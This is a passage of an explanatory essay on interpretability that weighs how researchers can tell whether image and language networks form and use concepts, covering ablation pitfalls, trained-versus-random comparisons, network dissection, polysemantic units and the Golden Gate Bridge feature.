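- Exploitability: the system can use this information.
- Behaviour: using the information enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the property, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- Role: the state is part of the causal mechanism that produces this behaviour.

In Yetman's example, someone who could only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit the information it carries about streets. The map also carries information about what ink the printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who uses it to find their way, because nothing they do with it is related to ink. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are enough for a representation, but leaves open whether such representations are concepts. Before applying either list, a researcher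 has to specify the vehicle and the content separately, because "feature" can mean either, a point Yetman credits to Williams and colleagues (2025).

Human concepts suggest a stricter test of whether a network uses a concept. Boge quotes research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who do worse at naming things, sorting them, matching words to pictures and giving definitions. A patient who misses a particular item in one of these tasks will probably miss it in the others, which suggests that the patient has lost one thing that all the tasks depend on. If a state inside a network functions like a concept, ablating it should cause related failures in different tasks.

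An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the state. Suppose units u and v both respond to dogs, and the output is whichever of the two is larger. If both are 1, setting either unit to 0 leaves the output at 1. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

### When interventions mislead

Interventions can also suggest that a network uses a state when it doesn't, because they can put the network into a condition that no input would produce. Its behaviour in that condition may reveal little about how it normally works.

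With ordinary bulbs, the two hidden units of the first lamp network take only three combinations of values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Ablating h₂ when both lamps are on produces (2, 0), which isn't one of them. We can still interpret the result, because we know the formula for the output. In a deep network, the later layers were fitted only to combinations that occurred in training, so their response to others could be almost arbitrary.

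A direction may even pass every test so far although the network never uses it. Suppose unit u is 1 if a picture contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't, but no later unit receives u. Unit v is 0 for every picture, and the network's output is 4v. The output is therefore always 0, whether or not there is a dog. Now consider the direction halfway between the two units,

φ = (0.71, 0.71)

For a picture with a dog, the activations (u, v) are (1, 0) and the strength along φ is 0.71. Without a dog, the activations are (0, 0) and the strength is 0, so a probe along φ would detect dogs perfectly. Adding φ to the activations for a picture without a dog gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the output to about 2.8. Removing φ from the activations for a picture with a dog leaves (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the output to −2. But φ tracks dogs through u and affects the output through v, which never changes unless somebody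 intervenes.

As a precaution, researchers can use only values recorded from real inputs. In the lamp network, they could replace (2, 1) with (1, 0), recorded when one lamp was on, and the output would correctly change from 0 to 1. But this changes both units, so it doesn't isolate h₂. Changing h₂ alone always creates an unnatural combination, because the value of h₁ determines the value of h₂ for any ordinary input. In larger networks too, the more precisely researchers isolate a state, the more they separate it from everything that normally accompanies it.

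Changing a network's activations can itself create the effect that researchers observe. They can partly guard against this by checking that the altered activations stay within the range that real inputs produce, and by comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. They can also change the property in the input. If removing the dog from a photograph changes the output in the same way as removing the direction thought to represent dogs, the intervention is less likely to have created the effect.

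### Can the state be wrong?

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information in the sense used so far is always true, whereas a representation can be false. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, but someone who sees smoke can wrongly believe that there is a fire.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a task that depends partly on whether two faces show the same expression. Suppose a network's state for "same" becomes active when the expressions differ, and the network gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network misrepresented the expressions as the same, and that this helps explain the error. A researcher can look for this pattern by collecting the network's errors, checking whether the state was wrongly active, and correcting the state to see whether the answer becomes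 right.

Yetman doesn't include misrepresentation among his conditions for representation, and he objects to tying representation to success. Someone who uses their compass to line up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. A network's output errors may therefore come from how it uses a state rather than from the state itself.

The test also needs a standard of correctness, which is hard to find inside a network, as we saw in the example of the brighter bulb. Landau and Keren (2026) use Fodor's "disjunction problem" to raise the same difficulty in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If a horse in poor light activates a state that normally responds to dogs, the state may misrepresent the horse as a dog, or it may correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". If researchers decide what a state represents after seeing what activates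 it, they can explain away any error.

Researchers should therefore say what they think a state represents before testing it. The state's effects later in the system give some guidance. Suppose the state causes a robot to throw a stick and wait for the animal to fetch it. That response suits dogs but not horses, whatever the light. This favours "dog" over "dog, or horse in poor light", although it can't exclude every alternative.

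### Did training produce the state?

The comparison by Chizat and colleagues showed that random features can be useful, so a network may contain useful features before it has learned anything. To establish that a network developed a feature itself, a researcher should therefore apply the same tests to an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and trained each autoencoder on activations from 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 times as many directions as there were activations in the layer it was trained on, and the autoencoder used 32 of those directions for each token.

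They then used another language model to estimate how easily people could interpret the directions. For each sparse autoencoder, they chose 100 directions at random. The other model read texts that strongly activated a direction and wrote an explanation, such as "words for colours". It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new texts were the ones that activated the direction. They scored these judgments on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect judgments get 1.

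Heap and colleagues compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. The second kept the trained vectors for individual tokens but had random weights everywhere else. The third had the weights Pythia had before training. As a control, they used a trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

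In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

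Structure in language may be especially easy to mistake for structure a network has learned, because many words are both rare and meaningful. For example, even a network with random weights turns the vector for "serendipitous" into a fairly distinctive pattern of activations. A sparse autoencoder can learn a direction for that pattern, which can be accurately explained as "the word 'serendipitous'". The direction is easy to interpret even though its structure comes from the text rather than from training.

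A different measure did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each direction's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A direction that responds only to "serendipitous" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy isn't proof of abstraction, though, since the control also had high entropy, and there it came from noise.

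These results undermine the inference from "people can interpret this direction" to "the network learned this feature". Trained networks may still have learned features, and Heap and colleagues think some of the directions in trained models clearly come from learned computation. The results also largely don't affect tests of whether a network uses a feature, because a random language model predicts text very badly and so has no competent behaviour for a feature to explain.

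If a researcher claims that a feature arose because it helped with a particular task, training the same architecture on the same inputs for a different task gives a more informative comparison than an untrained network. If the feature appears in both trained networks, it may be learned, but the first task doesn't explain why the network learned it.

### Similar states in different networks

A feature that many networks develop independently is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In 2024, Huh and colleagues observed that larger and more capable networks organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even if one network works with images and another with text. To explain this, they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that all these networks are approximating the same underlying reality.

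Units in different networks don't correspond one to one, so Huh and colleagues compared how similar each network's activations are for pairs of inputs. Suppose the activations for "dog" and "wolf" have a similarity of 0.9 in one network, while those for "dog" and "bridge" have a similarity of 0.1. If the similarities in a second network are nearly the same for these and other pairs, the two networks are aligned.

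Landau and Keren reply that alignment doesn't determine what the states represent. Two networks trained on pictures in which only basketballs are orange might be perfectly aligned because both group the pictures by colour. Their agreement would reflect a shared feature of the data and give us no reason to think the states represent "basketball" rather than "orange". Landau and Keren accept that networks may converge on useful statistical structure, but deny that convergence alone shows what the structure is about, let alone that it is the structure of reality.

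Some of the reported alignment may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows as models get larger. For example, if each comparison has a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive match by luck, ten independent comparisons have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one, and 500 have a chance of over 99 per cent. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the growth in possible accidental correlations, many of the alignment effects disappeared. More modest similarities remained, which they interpret as convergence on local structure relevant to particular tasks.

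Convergence is therefore most useful as evidence of where a concept came from. But networks trained on much the same photographs or web pages don't provide independent evidence. Researchers also still have to test what a shared state tracks and whether each network uses it.

### Does performance justify positing a state?

Boge would attribute a functional concept proxy to a network based on its performance alone, as we do with concepts in people and animals. Pepperberg's experiments gave good evidence that Alex had some grasp of sameness, even though nobody located a state for "same" in his brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett likewise argued that the best way to predict and explain what some systems do is to treat them as having beliefs and goals.

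Freiesleben, by contrast, wants an identifiable part of the network to meet his two criteria. Before accepting strong claims about representation, Landau and Keren similarly want researchers to identify the states that carry the content, show what these states do inside the network, and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures.

The two lamp networks show a problem with relying on performance. They give identical outputs in all four cases, yet only the first has a unit for "both lamps on". Their performance in those cases gives us the same reason to posit such a unit in both networks, and we would be wrong about the second. Boge could reply that we need a wider range of tests. With the brighter bulb on and the other lamp off, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2, so a test of that case would distinguish them, but someone has to think of it.

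People are also quick to see minds behind behaviour. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) mention a classic experiment in which people watched simple geometric shapes move and described chases, fights and escapes. They argue that fluent language has a similar effect, and that we should separate what we observe a system doing from claims about the capacities behind it.

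When a network seems to have developed a concept, the simplest alternative explanation is often memorisation, whether or not anyone has found an internal state that corresponds to the concept. Suppose a network is trained on 10,000 of the million possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. If it gets 99 per cent of the rest right, a table of remembered answers can't explain its performance. A table might explain it if the network succeeds only on questions close to those it has seen. Memorisation is harder to check for in a language model, because its training text is so large that an apparently new question may have appeared there in some form.

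Yetman argues that representations are worth positing because they unify explanations of robust behaviour. A squirrel finds its way to a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. If we assume that it represents the feeder's position, one explanation covers all these cases, whereas an explanation in terms of its nerves and muscles would be different for each route. But unification isn't sufficient, because, as Yetman points out, the most unified account of everything is "what happens, happens". Positing a concept should also lead to specific predictions that are correct where the rival account's are wrong.

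Performance can therefore be enough to show that a network has some way of taking account of a property, provided the tests are varied and rule out memorisation. It is weaker evidence that a single internal state is responsible, or that this state represents one thing rather than another. Boge's standard is adequate for the first claim, but the other two usually require examining the network's internal states.

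### A door that may recognise people with luggage

Boge allowed that a door trained by reinforcement learning might develop proxies for things its designers never had in mind. Suppose such a door stands at the entrance to a hotel near a station. It has a camera and controls how long and how wide it opens. Its reward falls as more heat escapes, and falls sharply if the door touches anyone. After training, it usually stays open for 4 seconds, but for people with luggage it opens wider and stays open for 7 seconds. Nobody labelled luggage, but researchers find a direction in one hidden layer along which activation is strong for these people, and suspect that it is a proxy for "person with luggage".

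The obvious alternative explanation is "person walking slowly". At this hotel, people nearly always walk slowly with luggage and fast without it, so both explanations fit the ordinary footage equally well. The researchers therefore make films in which luggage and speed vary separately. All results for this door are invented, and each column shows what we would expect if one of the explanations were true.

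| Person in the film | Strength if it tracks luggage (invented) | Strength if it tracks slowness (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| With luggage, slow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With luggage, fast | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Without luggage, slow | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Without luggage, fast | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first column of results, luggage raises the average strength by 0.7 and slowness raises it by 0.1. In the second, luggage raises it by 0.1 and slowness by 0.7. The researchers should also film a suitcase rolling through the door by itself. If the strength is still 0.9, the direction tracks luggage and not people with luggage. They should include things that were never in the training footage, such as a cello case. They should also include people in wide coats, in case the direction only tracks width.

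Other experiments would test the remaining requirements:

| Experiment | Would support the claim (invented) | Would count against it (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the direction to its usual strength for people without luggage | The door stays open 4.2 seconds for people with luggage, and still 4 for others | The times don't change, or fall to 2 seconds for everyone |
| Change a random direction by the same amount | No time changes by more than 0.1 seconds | The times change just as much as before |
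| Examine 50 cases where the door stayed open 7 seconds for someone without luggage | The direction was strong in 46 | The direction was strong in 5 |
| Train a probe for luggage on the trained door and on an untrained copy | It is right 95 and 70 per cent of the time | It is right 95 and 94 per cent of the time |
| Predict how long the door will stay open in 200 new films | Luggage predicts 182 correctly, and the person's width predicts 139 | Luggage predicts 150 correctly, and the person's width predicts 188 |

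The first experiment would be more convincing if lowering the direction also stopped the door from opening wider for people with luggage. One change would then disrupt two behaviours that depend on the same property, much as Alzheimer's disease affects both naming and sorting.

The direction may instead represent "person who needs more time", which is harder to rule out because the reward depended only on heat and contact, not luggage. If the direction stays weak when an old man with a stick arrives, that is a mistake on this interpretation but correct if the direction represents luggage. The width of the opening also favours luggage, because a wide opening is useful for suitcases but does little for someone who is merely slow.

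To find out why the direction arose, the researchers could train ten more doors with the same reward, and another ten in a simulation where luggage doesn't make people slower or wider. If the direction appeared in nine of the first ten but only one of the second ten, that would suggest it arose because luggage affected the reward. If it appeared in nearly all twenty, the camera images or the architecture would be a better explanation.

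The results might well be mixed. Suppose the results with the films strongly support luggage over every rival explanation, but lowering the direction changes nothing. In that case, the door might be using several overlapping directions, or the researchers might have found the wrong one. Boge could still attribute a proxy for "person with luggage" based on the door's performance, whereas Freiesleben would wait until somebody found the part responsible. Even if all the results were favourable, they would show only that the door can use the state for timing and width while someone is in front of the camera.

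## What has been found in networks trained on images?

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained to name places develops units that detect objects, although the only labels it gets are for whole scenes, such as "bedroom" or "street".

Researchers chose scenes because it is easier to say in advance what a network should represent for a scene than for a face. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might recognise faces just as well by dividing them differently. A bedroom has a bed, and probably a side table and a lamp, in no fixed arrangement, and the same lamp could stand in a living room. Objects are therefore a natural thing for a scene network to represent, although it could also have relied on textures or overall layout.

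Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. One learned from 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place and classified 50 per cent of new photographs correctly. The other learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and classified 57.4 per cent correctly.

To find out which parts of a photograph the scene network relied on, the researchers took a photograph it classified correctly and removed one piece at a time, always choosing the piece whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least. They stopped when the network misclassified the photograph. The simplified bedroom photographs still contained the bed in 87 per cent of cases, but a wall in only 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. The simplified bookstore photographs still contained a bookcase in 96 per cent of cases. The network's classifications clearly depended on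 beds and bookcases, but this alone doesn't show that any unit detected them.

They therefore examined the units as well. For each unit, they took the photographs that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, hiding a different small patch in every copy. A large change in activation showed that the hidden patch mattered. A unit in the last convolutional layer could in principle respond to anything within a square 195 pixels wide, but the area that mattered was on average only 72 pixels wide.

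Zhou and colleagues then cropped the photographs to these areas and showed online workers the 60 that activated each unit most. The workers described in their own words what the pictures had in common and marked any that didn't fit. They also said whether the common theme was a colour or simple element, a texture, a surface, part of an object, an object or a scene.

In each layer, around 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their pictures. Colours and simple elements, such as horizontal lines, were more common in the early layers, and objects were more common in the later ones. The scene network had more units for objects than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network had learned from labelled objects. The ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects.

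These object units are self-developed. Zhou and colleagues mention that Le had already found object units in a network trained without labels, but they found many more. We can't tell from the comparison with ImageNet how much of the difference came from the task, because the two networks were also trained on different photographs. Since the workers saw only the images that each unit responded to most strongly, a unit that counted as a lamp detector might have failed to respond to most lamps, or responded moderately to many other things.

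### Network dissection

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced a more systematic method, network dissection. It uses pictures in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, parts, materials and colours. Each detector in a convolutional network has an activation for every position in a picture, and researchers can compare this map of activations with the outlines. The method has four steps:

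1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the detector's activation at each position.
2. Keep only the positions where the activation is above a high threshold.
3. For each label, calculate how well these positions match the area that people gave that label.
4. Assign the detector the label that matches best, provided the match is good enough.

The measure of a match is the intersection over union,

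IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

Suppose the pictures contain 100,000 small squares. People have labelled 1,000 of them "airplane", and the detector is strongly active in 500 of the 100,000. The score depends on how many squares are in both groups.

| Squares in both groups | Squares in at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (expected by chance) | 1,495 | 0.003 |
| 58 | 1,442 | 0.04 |
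| 346 | 1,154 | 0.30 |
| 500 (the most possible) | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Bau and colleagues set the threshold for a match at a score of 0.04. Freiesleben objects that they didn't explain this threshold and that even the best examples they showed reached only about 0.30. He is right about the threshold, because a detector could pass it while responding mostly to other things. In the example, a score of 0.04 is about twelve times what chance would produce, but 442 of the 500 squares where the detector is strongly active would contain no airplane.

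The score of 0.30 is better than it sounds, because it would mean that more than two thirds of the detector's squares were on airplanes. Even if the detector were strongly active only on airplanes, it would score at most 0.50 here, because its squares cover too small an area. A detector that responds only to tails would also score badly, however reliable it was.

Freiesleben reports that even in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for matching a label. Only about a quarter of the labels matched any unit, while "airplane" matched up to 37. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, the match with human labels got worse. The network's own units therefore match these labels better than arbitrary directions do, though some other set of directions might match them better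 still.

A network doesn't need such units to perform well. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that could push units to respond more or less selectively to one class. Discouraging selectivity could improve accuracy, while encouraging it made accuracy worse. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably don't store human concepts in single units, but thinks they may well learn some of those concepts.

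A network might instead represent a concept as a direction across many units. Kim and colleagues used concept activation vectors to look for such directions, and found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. Another relied on gender to recognise aprons, which it associated with women. Here too, such a direction may not represent exactly what the researcher had in mind, but testing only single units could have missed both associations.

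### What happens when researchers remove the units?

Network dissection shows only what a unit responds to. In a 2018 follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues removed units from image networks to see what else the units did. Freiesleben reports that this had little effect on overall accuracy, but that accuracy on the affected classes fell by around 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would probably only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes, and counts this as evidence against the claim that the units represent airplanes.

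That inference is doubtful. If the 37 units can stand in for one another, removing one might do little harm even if removing all of them would do a lot. We should also expect removing a specialised unit to harm a few classes and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Still, Freiesleben reasonably asks for units whose removal destroys a concept's role in the network's predictions.

Networks that produce pictures come closer to meeting this demand. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. Training improves both, so the generator's pictures become more realistic. If the photographs all show conference rooms, nobody has to label the scene or objects in it, such as curtains.

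López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, describes experiments by Bau and colleagues (2018) on networks that generate images. In a network that generated conference rooms, a set of 20 units in a layer of 512 was responsible for curtains. As the researchers switched these units off one by one, fewer curtains appeared, while other objects appeared as often as before. This is better evidence than the removals in classifiers, because the researchers removed a group of units and only the curtains were affected.

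The researchers could also add objects by forcing units to be active. The network drew each new object to fit its surroundings, and adding a window could produce reflections on other things in the room. Sometimes nothing appeared, but forcing the units for one kind of object never produced another kind. The surroundings also affected whether objects could be added or removed. Activating the door units in the middle of the sky often had no effect, and some chairs usually remained in a conference room even after the researchers switched off the chair units.

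López-Rubio takes this as evidence that the network has learned where objects belong. That seems right, but it is also a limitation if concepts must recombine freely. Someone who can think about doors and the sky can imagine a door in the sky. The door units helped draw buildings, but often couldn't produce a door in a setting where doors don't normally occur. In Boge's terms, they look like a functional concept proxy for *door* relative to the task of drawing ordinary scenes.

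### Were the categories already in the pictures?

López-Rubio argues that networks trained on images form visual categories spontaneously. He uses a modest notion of a concept, taken from Buckner, and defines a unit's category as the set of pictures that activate it above a threshold. Because the networks don't process language and nobody told them about chairs or tables, he concludes that such categories are intrinsic to collections of pictures and don't depend on grammar, and that only the words for them are arbitrary. He thinks this supports a mild form of empiricism.

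López-Rubio also thinks it unlikely that researchers are imagining the categories. People give the networks no information about objects during training, so they can't have supplied the categories then. People do interpret the units afterwards, but the workers who judged the units didn't communicate with one another, and their answers had to agree with labels that other people had given.

This is a good reply to the charge that the categories exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't show that they are intrinsic to the pictures. People chose what to photograph and sorted the photographs into kitchens and bedrooms, which differ because of what people do with stoves and beds. López-Rubio also notes that some architectures learn to recognise or generate scenes without developing any high-level categories. If so, the pictures don't determine the categories by themselves. They contain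 regularities that make *chair* useful to represent, but only some networks represent it.

He calls the categories emergent partly because nothing in the training goal refers to objects. But Zhou and colleagues' argument about scenes makes the result less surprising. If the objects in a room largely determine what kind of room it is, then detecting objects helps a network name rooms.

Under López-Rubio's definition, a unit also can't misclassify anything, since a stool that activates a chair unit strongly enough belongs to that unit's category. He accepts this, and leaves open whether the categories meet any objective standard of correctness. His argument is therefore about whether networks can learn to sort things without being told the classes, not about whether their internal states can play the other roles of a concept.

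### The cat-and-car unit

Many units don't seem to respond to just a single category. To find out what activates a unit, researchers often use activation maximisation. They start with an arbitrary picture and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the unit's activation, without changing the network's weights. Freiesleben describes a unit for which this produced cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on the starting picture and the settings. He doubts that we can assign a unit any meaning based on such unnatural pictures.

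The most famous of these units is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image network that Google developed in 2014. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues wrote that it "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The usual explanation for such mixed responses was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one possible explanation. A comment on that post imagines someone with no concept of entropy studying a device that measures it. The reading goes up when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. This person might conclude that the device has two unrelated functions, because they lack the concept that connects them.

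Some evidence from InceptionV1 seemed to favour superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The autoencoders separated some units with several meanings into features with narrower meanings, and revealed curve detectors that nobody had noticed when looking at single units. We would expect both results under superposition.

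In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known examples. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents this as a working hypothesis. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his account of returning to the pictures for the cat-and-car unit, which he had seen hundreds of times. He spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and decided it was a V shape.

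A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both come to a point. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the unit that responds to both also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

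The pool table and the train are the most useful of these examples because neither is a cat or a car. The Dobermann and the snail don't help much, since a unit for cats and cars should ignore them too. Testing a cat whose face looks round, or a car seen directly from the side, would be more informative. The cat legs in the original description also need explaining. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. That is a weaker claim than saying the unit detects only V shapes.

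A unit for V shapes could still help to recognise a cat. Suppose V is 1 when there is a V shape, fur is 1 when there is fur, and both are otherwise 0. A later unit could then calculate

cat = ReLU(V + fur − 1)

which is 1 for a furry V shape and 0 for a shiny one. This has the same form as the lamp network's unit for "both lamps on". Cammarata reports more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and later units could combine these in a similar way. If he is right, units like 4e:55 have clearer meanings than people thought, but they mean neither *cat* nor *car*. A unit can have a single meaning without matching any concept that people would normally use to describe the picture.

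### Does a network pack unrelated things together?

Cammarata also reconsiders the original example of superposition. In the 2020 paper, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog units in the next layer. He and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing information about cars there for later units to recover. He now says that no later unit reads that combination of dog units, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

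He calls his alternative recursive generalisation, in which a unit starts with one meaning and develops related ones during training. In a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think them unrelated. The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, units that respond to the same subject in both pictures and writing. Cammarata was one of its authors, but says he hadn't yet watched such units grow during training.

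He has since trained new versions of InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and the amount of training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had broader units, such as one for all cars, while larger networks had separate units for many kinds of car.

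This last result matters most for the dispute. If networks packed unrelated properties together whenever they ran short of units, smaller networks should have more units that respond to either cats or cars, but Cammarata reports that they merged related things instead. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did use superposition, but their properties had nothing in common, so there were no related ones to merge. Photographs contain many kinds of car, and a network can benefit from detecting cars even if it can't tell the kinds apart.

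The improved architecture is weaker evidence about the original network, because the changes might have removed superposition that the original had. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, and says that its hardest-to-interpret units expanded to cover related meanings, not arbitrary mixtures. But he judged for himself which meanings count as related.

Cammarata's critics have focused on this point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a unit with one meaning is too loose, and that several of his examples still have more than one meaning.

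The objection is serious, because almost any two things have something in common, and a long enough description will cover both. One of the units that Cammarata found in a language model tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. That description may be accurate, but if descriptions can be this specific, a plausible one isn't enough to show that a unit has a single meaning. It also has to predict the unit's response to new inputs better than a list of separate meanings does.

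Some of his examples come closer to passing such a test. In a frontier language model, he found a unit that responded mainly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. The Bengali also fit once he translated it. The addresses could easily have decoded to something else, so this match is harder to dismiss than a resemblance between two pictures.

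Cammarata's figures for language models need similar care. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the units in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 units. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is roughly 90 per cent. thezvi points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata says the number depends on how many of a unit's weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

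Weak activations also matter for another of Nanda's worries, that a researcher may correctly identify what a unit mostly does without being able to guarantee that it does nothing else, perhaps in combination with other units. A partial account may be enough to establish whether *V shape* plays any part in recognising cats, but it isn't enough to rule out an unexpected use.

thezvi concludes that the work is a solid contribution that Cammarata in some ways overstates, and that it changes how many units we should expect to have one central meaning. A technical companion paper has yet to appear, so other researchers can't yet check most of the measurements.

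### Properties that don't fit a single direction

Even if most units have clear meanings, some properties may not be found in individual units. Thomas Fel, who studied large vision models at Harvard before moving to Goodfire, prefers to call these models a glass box rather than a black box. In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, he says of their weights and geometry, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

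One difficulty is that researchers may be looking for the wrong shape. Goodfire argues that networks often represent concepts as manifolds, which are curved shapes that can have several dimensions, whereas sparse autoencoders look only for straight lines. The direction in which a car is facing shows why this matters. If a layer stored the angle θ along a single line from 0 to 360 degrees, cars facing 1 degree and 359 degrees would be at opposite ends, although they look almost the same. Two units can avoid this by storing

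(cos θ, sin θ)

As the car turns, the activations move around a circle and return to where they started.

A sparse autoencoder might represent this circle with four arrows, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A car at 45 degrees has activations of (0.71, 0.71), so the first two arrows would each have a strength of 0.71. A researcher could easily give each arrow a roughly correct label, but the network would have one continuous representation of direction, not four separate features. Removing one arrow would disrupt some angles and leave others intact, which could look like evidence for a separate concept of "facing left".

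The same could be true of Cammarata's pose units. Each may respond to one pose clearly enough to be described simply, while the network uses the whole group to represent how poses vary. To find out, researchers would have to rotate an object gradually and see whether the activations follow a smooth curve. They would then have to move the activations along that curve and test whether later layers respond as if the object had turned.

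## What has been found in language models?

A language model learns from text in which people have already named most of the things they care about. If researchers find a feature for bridges in the model, the category came from people. The feature is undesigned only in the sense that nobody specified the internal state that represents bridges.

The best-known early example is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues described in 2017, in a network that had learned only to predict text. *MindCraft* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as early evidence that networks come to represent abstract properties, in this case whether a text is positive or negative.

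### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three sparse autoencoders on it, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active for each token, and these directions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

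For one direction in the largest dictionary, the texts that activated it most were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers then checked whether the feature responds to the bridge and little else. They collected roughly 1,000 texts that activated it and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score each from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (clearly refers to the bridge). The texts that activated the feature strongly got high scores. Those that activated it weakly included some about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

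The essay *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after its strongest activations, because most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the scores. Suppose a feature is strongly active for 50 texts, all about the bridge, and weakly active for 950, of which only 100 are about the bridge. The label is then wrong for 85 per cent of the texts.

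Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that weak activations are less specific. They were not too concerned, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and rounding small ones to zero can make a feature more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. That is a good defence of the name if later layers ignore weak activations, but they may not. In the discussion below the essay, a reader imagines another feature that adds the bridge feature to one for positive sentiment. We could explain the combined feature when the bridge feature was strong, but not when both of its inputs were weak.

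It is harder to test whether the feature ever fails to respond to the bridge, because the researchers had no unbiased way to generate texts about it. They made only a basic check, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In every language they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. An encyclopedia's opening sentence is an easy case, but these results rule out the simplest rival explanation, that the feature responds only to the English words "Golden Gate Bridge".

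### What happened when researchers turned it up?

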